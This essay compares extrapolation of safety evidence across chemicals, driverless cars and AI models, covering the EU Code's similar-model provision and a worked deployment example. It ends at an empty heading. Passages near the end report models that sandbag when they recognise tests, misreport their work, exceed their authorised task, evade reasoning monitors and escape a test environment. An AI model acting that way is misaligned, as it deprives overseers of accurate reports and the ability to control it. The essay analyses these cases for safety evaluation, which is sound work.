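Chemical regulators have long had to decide on substances that nobody has tested, and road authorities now have to decide on driverless taxis in new cities. Both accept some extrapolated results under certain conditions. An EU code of practice has applied the same idea to AI models since 2025, and developers have their own rules for when an earlier model's evaluations still apply to a newer one.

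### Read-across between chemicals

*Read-across* means predicting how an untested substance, the target, will behave from tests on one or more similar substances, the sources. A manufacturer that needs to know whether a solvent harms fertility can avoid dosing hundreds of rats by arguing that a tested solvent is similar enough for its result to apply. *Assessing read-across*, an announcement about the work of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), calls this the most common alternative to animal tests under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Read-across from a single source resembles filling in a missing value from its nearest neighbour, but REACH requires more than showing that the two substances are similar.

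Annex XI of REACH lets a company treat substances as a group if their structures make it likely that their properties are similar or follow a regular pattern. The similarity can come from a shared chemical group, from shared precursors or breakdown products, or from a constant trend in potency. The predicted results must also:

- be good enough for classifying the substance or assessing its risks
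- cover the main measurements of the test they replace
- cover a comparable or longer exposure, where duration matters
- come with adequate documentation of the method.

The law describes the prediction as interpolation within the group. Results for molecules with four, six and eight carbon atoms can support a claim about a molecule with seven, but the wording gives little support for a claim about a molecule with twelve.

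ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)*, first published in 2015, guides the agency's experts in judging these arguments. An expert first assigns the case to one of six scenarios, based on the number of source substances and the reason the company gives for expecting the same result. Scenarios 1 and 2 each use a single source. In scenario 1, the body or the environment turns the source and the substance being assessed into the same compound. In scenario 2, they remain different compounds but have the same type of effect. Scenario 6 uses several sources that have the same type of effect, with no relevant differences in strength.

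Each scenario has its own questions, called assessment elements. Scenarios 1 and 2 have nine each, four of which apply to every case with a single source. According to ECHA, the expert answers each question by choosing from predefined conclusions, which show the strengths and weaknesses of the case and therefore whether the prediction is acceptable. The procedure still depends on expert judgement, but experts assessing the same scenario have to answer the same questions.

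The reason for expecting two substances to have similar effects can matter more than the similarity itself. A 2025 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers applies the framework to isobutylparaben, a preservative that lacked data on sperm quality in rats exposed around birth, using butylparaben as the source substance. Adult bodies break both substances down into the same acid, which would suggest scenario 1. But nursing pups are less able than their mothers to break down butylparaben, so they may be exposed to more of the intact molecule. An argument based on the shared acid would miss any harm from that exposure, so the report treats scenario 2 as the most appropriate.

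The isobutylparaben case also used read-across to support a finding of hazard. If that finding is wrong, regulators may restrict a harmless substance. Companies more often use read-across to argue that a substance lacks a harmful effect, and a mistake then exposes people to that effect.

ECHA requires supporting evidence for the explanation. Common reasons for rejection include relying on similar structures alone, failing to identify the impurities in each substance, and lacking data on how the body absorbs and breaks down the substances. ECHA can also reject a company's case because the study of the source substance was too short or too poor to meet the requirement even for that substance.

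One remedy is a *bridging study*, a quicker test of whether the two substances behave alike. For the medication assistant, this could be 100 single questions in Yoruba and the same 100 in English. At group A's failure rate of 0.5%, the English answers would probably include no failures, so the developer would need graded safety scores to see a difference. If the Yoruba answers scored much worse, the developer would have good reason to reject group C's 3% as an estimate for group D.

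### Activity cliffs

The molecules 1-naphthylamine and 2-naphthylamine differ only in where a nitrogen group attaches to a pair of carbon rings. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies 2-naphthylamine, which caused bladder cancer in dye workers, as carcinogenic to humans, but considers the evidence on 1-naphthylamine insufficient to classify it. Chemists call a sharp difference in effect between nearly identical molecules an *activity cliff*.

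They can measure how steep a cliff is by dividing the difference in effect by the difference in structure:

steepness = |difference in potency| / (1 − similarity)

Potency is on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so if one molecule is 100 times as potent as another, the difference is 2. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. At a similarity of 0.95, the steepness is 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40, while at 0.5 it is only 4. Like the smallest possible L in a Lipschitz condition, this ratio is calculated only from tested pairs, so it can't rule out a cliff at an untested molecule.

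ECHA asks for a mechanism because a small change in a substance's structure can make a large difference to its toxicity. If toxicologists know which enzyme turns a substance into a poison, they can assess whether a structural change would affect that process. They can't determine this from overall similarity. A small change to a chatbot question, such as from 5 mg to 50 mg, can also make a large difference, but developers can rarely explain in advance which small changes will matter.

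### Driverless cars and the limits of mileage

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a company has designed an automated vehicle to drive itself. It can include places, times of day, weather, and types of road or traffic. For example, a company might limit its cars to driving in one city, on streets with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, when there is no snow. The domain is a declared limit on the target distribution. If a fully driverless car can't continue within its domain, it has to stop safely on its own.

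Companies can't establish the safety of such a car by test driving alone, because deaths are too rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would need to drive. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be about e^(−n × 1.09/100,000,000). Setting this chance to 5% gives:

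n = 3.00 × 100,000,000 / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

By the rule of three, about 275 million miles of driving without a death would show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the mileage required. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at that rate.

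Counting injuries instead of deaths gives results sooner. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the same 95% confidence. But inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries is another extrapolation, because the car might avoid common minor collisions and still cause unusual, severe ones. The calculation also assumes that the software and the mix of roads stay the same, which is unlikely over 12 years.

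An operator therefore can't repeat the whole demonstration in each city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, argues that its software has learned general driving skills, and uses local driving to check for exceptions. It runs its cars in a new city with a person at the wheel and compares the software's performance with an established baseline. It refines the software where local conditions differ, and lets employees ride without a driver before opening the service to the public. It also cites simulation results and its record elsewhere.

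Driving in the new city can reveal that the software misreads an unfamiliar kind of junction, but it provides almost no direct evidence about the risk of deaths. At the human fatality rate, a million miles there would produce about 0.01 deaths, so even a considerably worse driver would probably complete them without one. The evidence that fatal risk is low in the new city still has to come from results in the old ones.

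California requires manufacturers of self-driving cars to justify extrapolating beyond the conditions they tested. To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer has to describe the car's operational design domain and certify that the car can't drive itself outside it. The manufacturer also needs approval to enlarge the domain. Other states have asked for less, so how strong the evidence must be depends on the state.

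A list of permitted conditions can still miss a combination of them. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but when a power cut disabled lights across San Francisco in December 2025, some cars first sent confirmation requests to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the delays added to congestion. The cars' ability to handle one dark junction didn't show how the service would cope with hundreds of them.

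### The EU provision on similar AI models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out something close to read-across between AI models. Its safety chapter, which was drafted by expert groups that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers of these models must assess four named risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The medication assistant's developer would probably fall outside the chapter, unless it had also built one of these models.

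A provider can reduce some of its duties for a new model by comparing it with a *safe reference model*. A model can be a reference for a particular risk if:

- it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report
- the provider has "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards
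- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

The Code assumes that providers have enough visibility into their own models. It extends this assumption to another company's model only if the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training).

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if:

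- the provider doesn't foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario"
- its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's
- there are "no known differences" that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The provider may ignore minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

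A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluators before release, and the provider doesn't have to give external evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The provider doesn't have to publish a summary of that report either. But it still has to assess the model, monitor its use and explain to the AI Office how both sets of conditions are met.

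Like the REACH wording, these conditions mainly allow claims within the tested range. A provider can extend a result to a smaller or weaker model, but a clearly more capable one must go through the full process. This avoids the hardest kind of extrapolation across models, since nobody has assessed the abilities of the most capable new model before.

### How the similar-model test could go wrong

The benchmark condition is hard to apply because scores vary by chance and the Code doesn't define "negligible" numerically. If two models each answer about 40% of 500 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of sampling error of about ±6 points, or somewhat less if both answer the same questions. With no allowance for chance, an equally capable model would score no higher on all of five independent benchmarks only about 3% of the time. But with an allowance of 6 points,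 a model that is truly 6 points better would pass any one benchmark about half the time.

Small increases could also accumulate. If each of five successive new models scores 2 points higher than its predecessor and uses it as the reference, the fifth scores 10 points above the original model, although no single increase exceeded the margin. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, but the Code doesn't explicitly state whether a model that used the exemptions meets this condition. Comparing every new model with the most recent one assessed without exemptions would prevent this accumulation.

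The route for older models doesn't require a reference model to have gone through the Code's assessment. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the drafting chairs name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code came out. All three were available before the Code was published, so they meet the first condition. They are now well behind the strongest models, so this route is mostly limited to smaller or cheaper models.

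A low score can also be misleading, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately does badly will look less capable than the reference model. Samwald and colleagues include this behaviour in their definition of deception, and the Code requires providers to use methods that reduce the risk of it. Even an accurate score measures only ability, and a less capable model can still be more willing to deceive. The third condition covers such a difference only if somebody knows about it. ECHA, by contrast, can reject a read-across case because the company hasn't investigated.

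Relying on the provision also means extrapolating across models, in addition to any extrapolation across inputs. Suppose the medication assistant's developer replaces the underlying model and shows that the new version does as well on groups A, B and C. If the developer then claims a 3% failure rate for group D, it is assuming that D resembles C and that the two versions differ no more on D than they did on the tested groups. Close scores on some inputs don't guarantee close scores on others, as Boglioni and colleagues found with two language models. Those models came from different families, however, and might well fail the third condition.

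### The Code's current status

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and a provider that doesn't sign has to comply in another way.

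The legal obligations behind the Code have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

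Martino Lena objects that providers' own criteria still partly define what counts as safe, and that providers don't have to disclose that decisions such as when to stop testing are choices they made. The similar-model provision is a partial exception, because the provider must justify its choice of reference model to the AI Office. But models covered by this provision are exempt from the public summary, so outsiders may not learn which reference model a provider chose, or that it relied on one.

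Incidents after release can invalidate a comparison with a reference model. Providers must update their reports if a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, so an incident involving a reference model could affect every model that depends on it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

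Evidence from real use should make some of these errors easier to find. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 meeting at which the AI Office explained how data on a model's use can complement pre-release tests. When a model is treated as similar to a reference model, such data could show whether people use the two in the same way.

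### When developers re-evaluate their own models

Developers also specify in their safety frameworks when they will run a new assessment. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several of these frameworks with the Code, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2.

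Anthropic's old policy had the most precise rule. A new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. "Notably more capable" meant either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Always comparing with the last fully assessed model avoided the drift described above. Anthropic decided in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 didn't meet the threshold, but ran some of the evaluations anyway.

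Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, puts more weight on regular risk reports that cover its models together. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to discuss how the model changes the earlier analysis. This requires more judgement than a fourfold threshold, but a fixed threshold can miss a model that gains a dangerous ability with little extra compute.

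Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't address. These include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and major changes in how an existing model is available, such as letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI runs automated tests first, then deeper ones if the results suggest that the model may have reached a threshold.

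Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment at the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The company can therefore rely on the earlier assessment for an update with neither.

These rules mostly apply when a model gains ability. OpenAI's rule also applies when deployment changes, which is closer to an operational design domain. A change in behaviour without a gain in ability is easier to miss. In peralice's experiment, a line identifying the environment as a benchmark sharply reduced cheating in Claude Fable 5.2 but had almost no effect on the version before it. Comparing the two models' ability scores wouldn't show that the earlier model's result doesn't apply to the newer one.

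Developers can write the Code's conditions into their frameworks. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework with a section on similarly safe or safer models. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

Some frameworks also contain *marginal-risk clauses*, which let a developer relax its safeguards if models from other companies already pose the same danger. The developer can then argue from those models that its release adds little risk, even if the total risk is high. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

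### Comparing the three fields

| | Chemicals under REACH | Driverless cars in California | AI models under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as similar | Similar structure, and evidence for why the effect should be the same | Conditions within the declared domain, supported by the operator's evidence about its driving | No higher benchmark scores beyond a small margin, no materially different risk scenario and no known difference that materially raises the risk |
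| Who carries the burden of proof | The company, and ECHA can reject its case | The company, which needs a permit | The provider, which justifies the comparison to the AI Office |
| What happens outside the limits | The company runs the missing test or finds another accepted method | The car stops safely, and the company needs approval to enlarge the domain | The provider loses the exemptions and completes the parts of the assessment it skipped |

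Some of the Code's requirements come close to an operational design domain, though it has no direct equivalent. Providers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold, and update their reports if a material change in use undermines that case. They must also show *external validity*, meaning that test results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from real use. Unlike a car, which can check its location against a map, a model won't be able to check for itself many of the conditions in its provider's report.

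### Where the analogy with AI fails

Chemical regulators use standard safety factors for some kinds of extrapolation. To set a safe dose for people from an animal study, they often divide the highest dose that did not harm the animals by 100. This combines a factor of ten for differences between animals and people with another factor of ten for differences among people. A factor of ten would raise the medication assistant's 3% estimate for group D to 30%, but the choice of ten would be arbitrary because developers have few records of how failure rates change between languages, whereas toxicologists have compared many substances across species. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been, so results from withheld groups could eventually help to set one.

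A pure substance also stays the same after it is assessed, while a developer can change a chatbot's model, instructions or tools overnight. After any such change, the earlier test results may no longer apply. Car software changes too, but the operator controls the vehicles and can compare versions on recordings of the same roads.

Some users of an AI model try to get around its safety assessment, so a risk estimate that is correct for today's users may be too low for next month's. This problem doesn't arise with molecules or roads. A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, which isn't a concern when a solvent is tested on rats.

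The limits of a car's domain are mostly physical, and the company can program the car to stay inside them. The medication assistant could similarly detect Yoruba and refer the user to a pharmacist until somebody has tested group D. This would work for a language, which software can usually recognise, but less well for "long conversations in which the user is confused about the dose", because the assistant would have to detect the confusion to determine that it was outside its tested range.

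## Deciding whether to deploy on extrapolated evidence

The developer of the medication assistant estimated an overall failure rate of 1.10% by giving the untested Yoruba conversations (group D) the 3% rate measured in long English conversations (group C). Suppose the developer had decided, before running any tests, to release the assistant only if fewer than 1.2% of its answers would be unsafe. The estimate is below that limit, but part of it is a number that nobody measured. Five questions help to decide whether to rely on it:

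1. What failure rate, or what single event, would change the decision?
2. How much of the claim rests on untested inputs?
3. Has the extrapolation method correctly predicted withheld groups that were as far from the tested ones?
4. How severe would a failure be, and could anyone undo it?
5. Would somebody notice a failure in time to act?

The order can save work. If no possible failure rate in group D would change the decision, the developer doesn't need to know how well the method predicts that rate.

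### The rate or event that would change the decision

The tested groups contribute 0.95 percentage points to the overall rate, and group D contributes 5% of its own rate, r. The release limit therefore requires:

0.95% + 0.05 × r < 1.2%, so r < 5%

The decision depends on whether group D fails less than 5% of the time, which is easier to establish than its exact failure rate. This calculation ignores sampling error in groups A to C, and that error matters a lot.

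A limit like this one should depend on how the harm of an unsafe answer compares with the benefit of a safe one. Suppose the developer judges that one unsafe answer does as much harm as 19 safe answers do good. Benefit and harm are then equal when (1 − r) × 1 = r × 19, which also gives a rate of 5%. If an unsafe answer were as bad as 99 safe ones are good, the limit would be 1%, and the 3% estimate for group D would already exceed it.

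An overall limit allows high failure rates in small groups. It would let the assistant fail in 5% of Yoruba conversations, ten times the 0.5% rate for single English questions. A developer who wants to protect every group needs a limit for each one, and even a 2% limit would rule out group C.

Some failures should change the decision even if they happen only once, whatever the overall failure rate. Arthritis patients usually take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. If the assistant told one test user to take it daily, the developer would have reason to stop and investigate even if the other 2,700 answers were perfect. The developer should list such failures before testing, because it's tempting to explain them away afterwards.

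### How much of the claim rests on untested inputs

Group D supplies 0.15 of the 1.10 percentage points, or about 14% of the estimate. A claim about Yoruba speakers, however, depends entirely on untested inputs, so the same evidence can be adequate for the overall estimate in a release document and worthless for that claim.

The 14% also depends on who turns up. If Yoruba conversations make up 10% of use instead of 5%, and the other groups shrink in proportion, the tested groups contribute 0.90 points and the condition becomes:

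0.90% + 0.10 × r < 1.2%, so r < 3%

The copied estimate of 3% would then be exactly at the limit. The release may attract Yoruba speakers, so the developer should work out the condition for several plausible shares.

### The method's record on withheld groups

When the developer withheld group C, the method's prediction was far too low. A similar error for group D would mean a true rate of 5.5% if the error is additive, or 18% if it is multiplicative. Both are above 5%, so the method's one comparable test gives the developer no reason to trust it here.

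The chance of a large error matters even if 3% is the most likely value. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that group D fails 3% of the time and a 20% chance that it fails 20% of the time. The expected rate is:

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.4%

This would put the expected overall rate at 1.27%. That is above the limit even though the best guess is below it, because the bad case is much further from 3% than any good case could be. A developer who reports only the best guess doesn't show that the expected rate is above the limit.

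Chan lists several ways a regulator could respond to a developer with a poor record of predictions, from asking for more tests, through stricter monitoring, to blocking release until the predictions improve. He also notes that underestimating danger may harm society more than overestimating it. But a regulator that punished only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate every risk, so he suggests judging the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the predicted number.

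### Severity and early warning

A failure rate counts all unsafe answers equally, so advice to take a vitamin at the wrong time of day counts as much as advice to double a dose of warfarin, which may kill the patient. The developer could set a separate limit for each level of severity, but 21 recorded failures are too few to estimate the rate of the most severe kind.

Monitoring can compensate for a wrong estimate only if it catches failures before they do much harm. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week, 500 of them in Yoruba, and gives unsafe advice in 20% of those, or about 100 a week. If pharmacists review a random 1% of all conversations, they see 100 a week, of which about five are in Yoruba. The chance that all five are safe is 0.8⁵, or about a third. If they instead used 50 of their 100 reviews on Yoruba conversations, they would almost certainly find several failures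 in the first week.

Monitoring can also detect a problem without stopping it in time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours after the alert. That may be fast enough for a training run, but it would be too slow for a patient who takes a tablet as soon as the answer appears. For the most dangerous mistakes, a person or reliable software therefore has to check the answer before the patient sees it.

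Claims about safeguards can be extrapolations too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented this. Such testing is more informative about the attack that already happened than about attacks that use a different method.

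### Testing group D directly

For group D, collecting evidence is easier than arguing about similarity. If 59 independent Yoruba conversations produced only safe answers, the formula for tests that find no failures would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

But an acceptable assistant would usually fail this test. If group D's true rate is 3%, the chance of 59 safe answers in a row is 0.97⁵⁹, or about 17%. About five times out of six, the developer would reject a system that meets its limit. The developer would then be tempted to discount the failures or run the test again, and a test repeated until the system passes no longer provides 95% confidence.

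A larger test can allow some failures. Under each plan below, a system with a 5% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 17% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 28% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% | 40% |
| 10 | 336 | more than 99% | 57% |
| 22 | 624 | more than 99% | 81% |

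The extrapolated estimate helps the developer decide how many conversations to plan for, even though it can't justify the release. If the developer expects a rate of about 3%, it should plan for roughly 600 conversations instead of 59. If it expects 1%, about 120 would be enough.

The conversations must represent what Yoruba speakers will ask, and the reviewers must read Yoruba well enough to recognise unsafe advice. Machine-translated English conversations would meet neither condition. For example, they would omit the names people use for local medicines, and an assistant could pass a test of 624 such conversations but still fail real users.

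### What sampling error does to the decision

The calculation so far treats the 0.95 points from groups A to C as exact, but their standard error is about 0.22 points. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is therefore 0.95 + 1.645 × 0.22, or about 1.32%, which is above the release limit of 1.2% even without any failures from group D. If the assistant never failed in Yoruba, the developer could claim an overall rate below 1.2% with only about 87% confidence. If group D's rate were known to be exactly 3%, that confidence would fall to about 67%.

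No test of group D can fix this. To bring the upper limit down to 1.2% for a measured rate of 1.10%, the developer would need about 25,000 scored answers across all four groups, about nine times as many as it has, even if it divided them among the groups as efficiently as possible. The test would still succeed only about half the time, because the new measurement might by chance come out slightly above 1.10%.

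Making the assistant safer would take less work than proving such a thin margin. Suppose the developer halves the failure rate in long English conversations to 1.5% and everything else stays the same, including group D's 3% rate. The overall rate falls to about 0.88%, and around 2,000 answers would be enough to put the upper limit at 1.2%, again if the measured rates match the true ones.

The developer could instead apply the limit to the best estimate and ignore the interval. This is defensible when failures are mild, but the release document should state it. If D resembles C, the data support the claim "our best estimate is 1.10%" but not the claim "we are 95% confident that the rate is below 1.2%".

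### Releasing to everyone, leaving out group D, or testing it first

The developer has three main options. If the tested groups' rates are correct, the result of each option depends on how often the assistant really fails in Yoruba, as the table shows.

| Option | Overall rate if D fails 3% | Overall rate if D fails 20% | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 1.10% | 1.95% | Yoruba speakers carry the risk of a wrong estimate |
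| Leave out group D | 1.00% | 1.00% | Yoruba speakers get no help |
| Test D first with 624 conversations, and leave it out if it fails | 1.10% or 1.00% | 1.00% | Delay, and reviewers who read Yoruba |

Leaving out group D replaces an unknown failure rate with a smaller problem that is easier to measure, which is how often the restriction fails. Suppose the assistant detects 98% of Yoruba conversations and refers those users to a pharmacist. The other 2% make up 0.1% of expected use. Even if all of them ended in unsafe advice, the overall rate would rise only from 1.00% to about 1.10%. The developer must measure the detection rate on realistic messages, including ones that mix Yoruba and English.

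A restriction can also change who is in the remaining groups. Some Yoruba speakers will switch to English when the assistant turns them away, and they may describe their medicines less precisely than the people in the English test did. The developer would then have moved part of the problem into groups A and C, where its measured rates look reliable.

If the developer accounts for sampling error, leaving out group D isn't enough by itself. The remaining rate of 1.0% has a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, so the developer could claim a rate below 1.2% with only about 80% confidence.

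Testing first seems the best choice here, since running 624 conversations is little work compared with the harm from a 20% failure rate. The developer can release the assistant to the other groups in the meantime, if it accepts the evidence for those groups. Waiting for the test before releasing to anyone would make sense only if the developer couldn't reliably keep group D out.

### Why one bad result outweighs many good ones

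Suppose the developer still thinks there is an 80% chance that group D fails 3% of the time and a 20% chance that it fails 20% of the time. The developer then tests a single Yoruba conversation. A safe answer lowers the probability of the higher failure rate from 20% to about 17%, while an unsafe answer raises it to about 63%. It would take about ten safe answers to offset one unsafe answer.

The imbalance is larger for claims that a system will never do something, because a single confirmed failure refutes such a claim without any extrapolation, while reassuring results have to extend to everything else that users might send.

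Releasing a dangerous product is also a harder mistake to correct than delaying a safe one, because a developer can still release the delayed product but may not be able to undo the harm from the dangerous one.

Not every failure should block a release. With enough attempts, testers will find some unsafe answer from nearly any chatbot, and tail forecasts imply that the riskiest input gets riskier as the number of inputs grows. Adverse results can also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) corrected its published scores for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Models also sometimes behave worse in a test than in use because they misinterpret the test's purpose. The developer should therefore confirm a failure before acting on it, by reproducing it, having a qualified person judge it, and checking that a real user could plausibly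 send the same input.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September.

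*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name publicly.

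The model had also improved in being less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authorisation. These goals plausibly conflict because a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may do the same when the obstacle is a rule.

OpenAI's decision needed much less extrapolation than a release would have. The company had seen the behaviour and only had to assume it would also appear in ordinary use. To release the model, it would have had to argue that the behaviour was confined to the tests, or would be acceptably rare or mild among millions of users with untested tasks. The public accounts give no failure rates and no limit on what was acceptable, so outsiders can't tell how far the model was from meeting it, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to another model.

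A replacement arrived within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company had also paused training its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Like keeping the medication assistant away from group D, this restricted the conditions of use. It reduces what a misbehaving model can reach without requiring a prediction of its behavior.

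OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi, states that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6 Astra was the last Astra model released, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-6.2 compares with GPT-6.1, which OpenAI held back partly because of how it reported its work. The report also states that GPT-6.2 was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. If a safeguard depends on that monitoring, a good result for the previous model is weaker support for GPT-6.2.

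The delay therefore set OpenAI back fairly little, at least in time. That doesn't show the later release was justified, because the claim that the new model was "similar to the previous model on most tests" also has to extend to untested uses, and OpenAI found that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests.

### Where extrapolation enters a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or a stated assumption. Writing one for the medication assistant shows where the argument depends on extrapolation.

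Main claim: fewer than 1.2% of the assistant's answers will be unsafe in its first six months.

| Supporting claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Groups A to C contribute about 0.95 points | 2,700 test results |
| The four groups' shares of use will be as expected | Logs, or a survey of likely users |
| Group D fails less than 5% of the time | Extrapolation from group C |
| Reviewers recognise unsafe answers | Checks by a second reviewer |
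| The assistant behaves in use as it did in the test | An unchanged model, and no reaction to being tested |

All five supporting claims have to hold. If they are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. A strong result for groups A to C can't make up for a weak argument about group D. As the table also shows, testing group D directly would repair the case by replacing the extrapolation with a measurement.

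Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulators should require developers to write out such assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, consider tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. Evaluators usually list the ways in which a model could cause harm, design *proxy tasks* that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. This inference requires that:

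- the evaluators thought of every relevant way to cause harm
- a model that fails the proxy task can't succeed at the real one
- the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

The condition on proxy tasks is very demanding. Success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, because a system that could cause the same harm another way might fail the proxy and still be dangerous. For the medication assistant, English results could fully reassure the developer about Yoruba only if every system that gives unsafe advice in Yoruba also gave detectably unsafe advice in English, and there is no reason to believe that.

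GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates why one might doubt the assumption that a model shows its full ability in tests. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own biological tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did less well as a result, deliberately or not. The evidence doesn't establish this, and the two evaluators may have measured different skills. Either way, a safety case that cited only OpenAI's tests would have omitted the evidence against it.

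Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since domain experts can work out what a human attacker would try. They think the assumptions are much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, which might find methods no person would think of. They propose that developers publish the assumptions with a justification for each, and that outside experts review them. If the justification is inadequate, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests, and development of high-risk systems should stop.

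Read strictly, this rule would forbid almost every release, because even the next English question is an input nobody tested. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with catastrophic risks, where such caution is easier to defend. For a medication assistant, a proportionate version would require the developer to declare the assumption about group D and to exclude the group if reviewers find the justification too weak.

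### The case for releasing before everything has been tested

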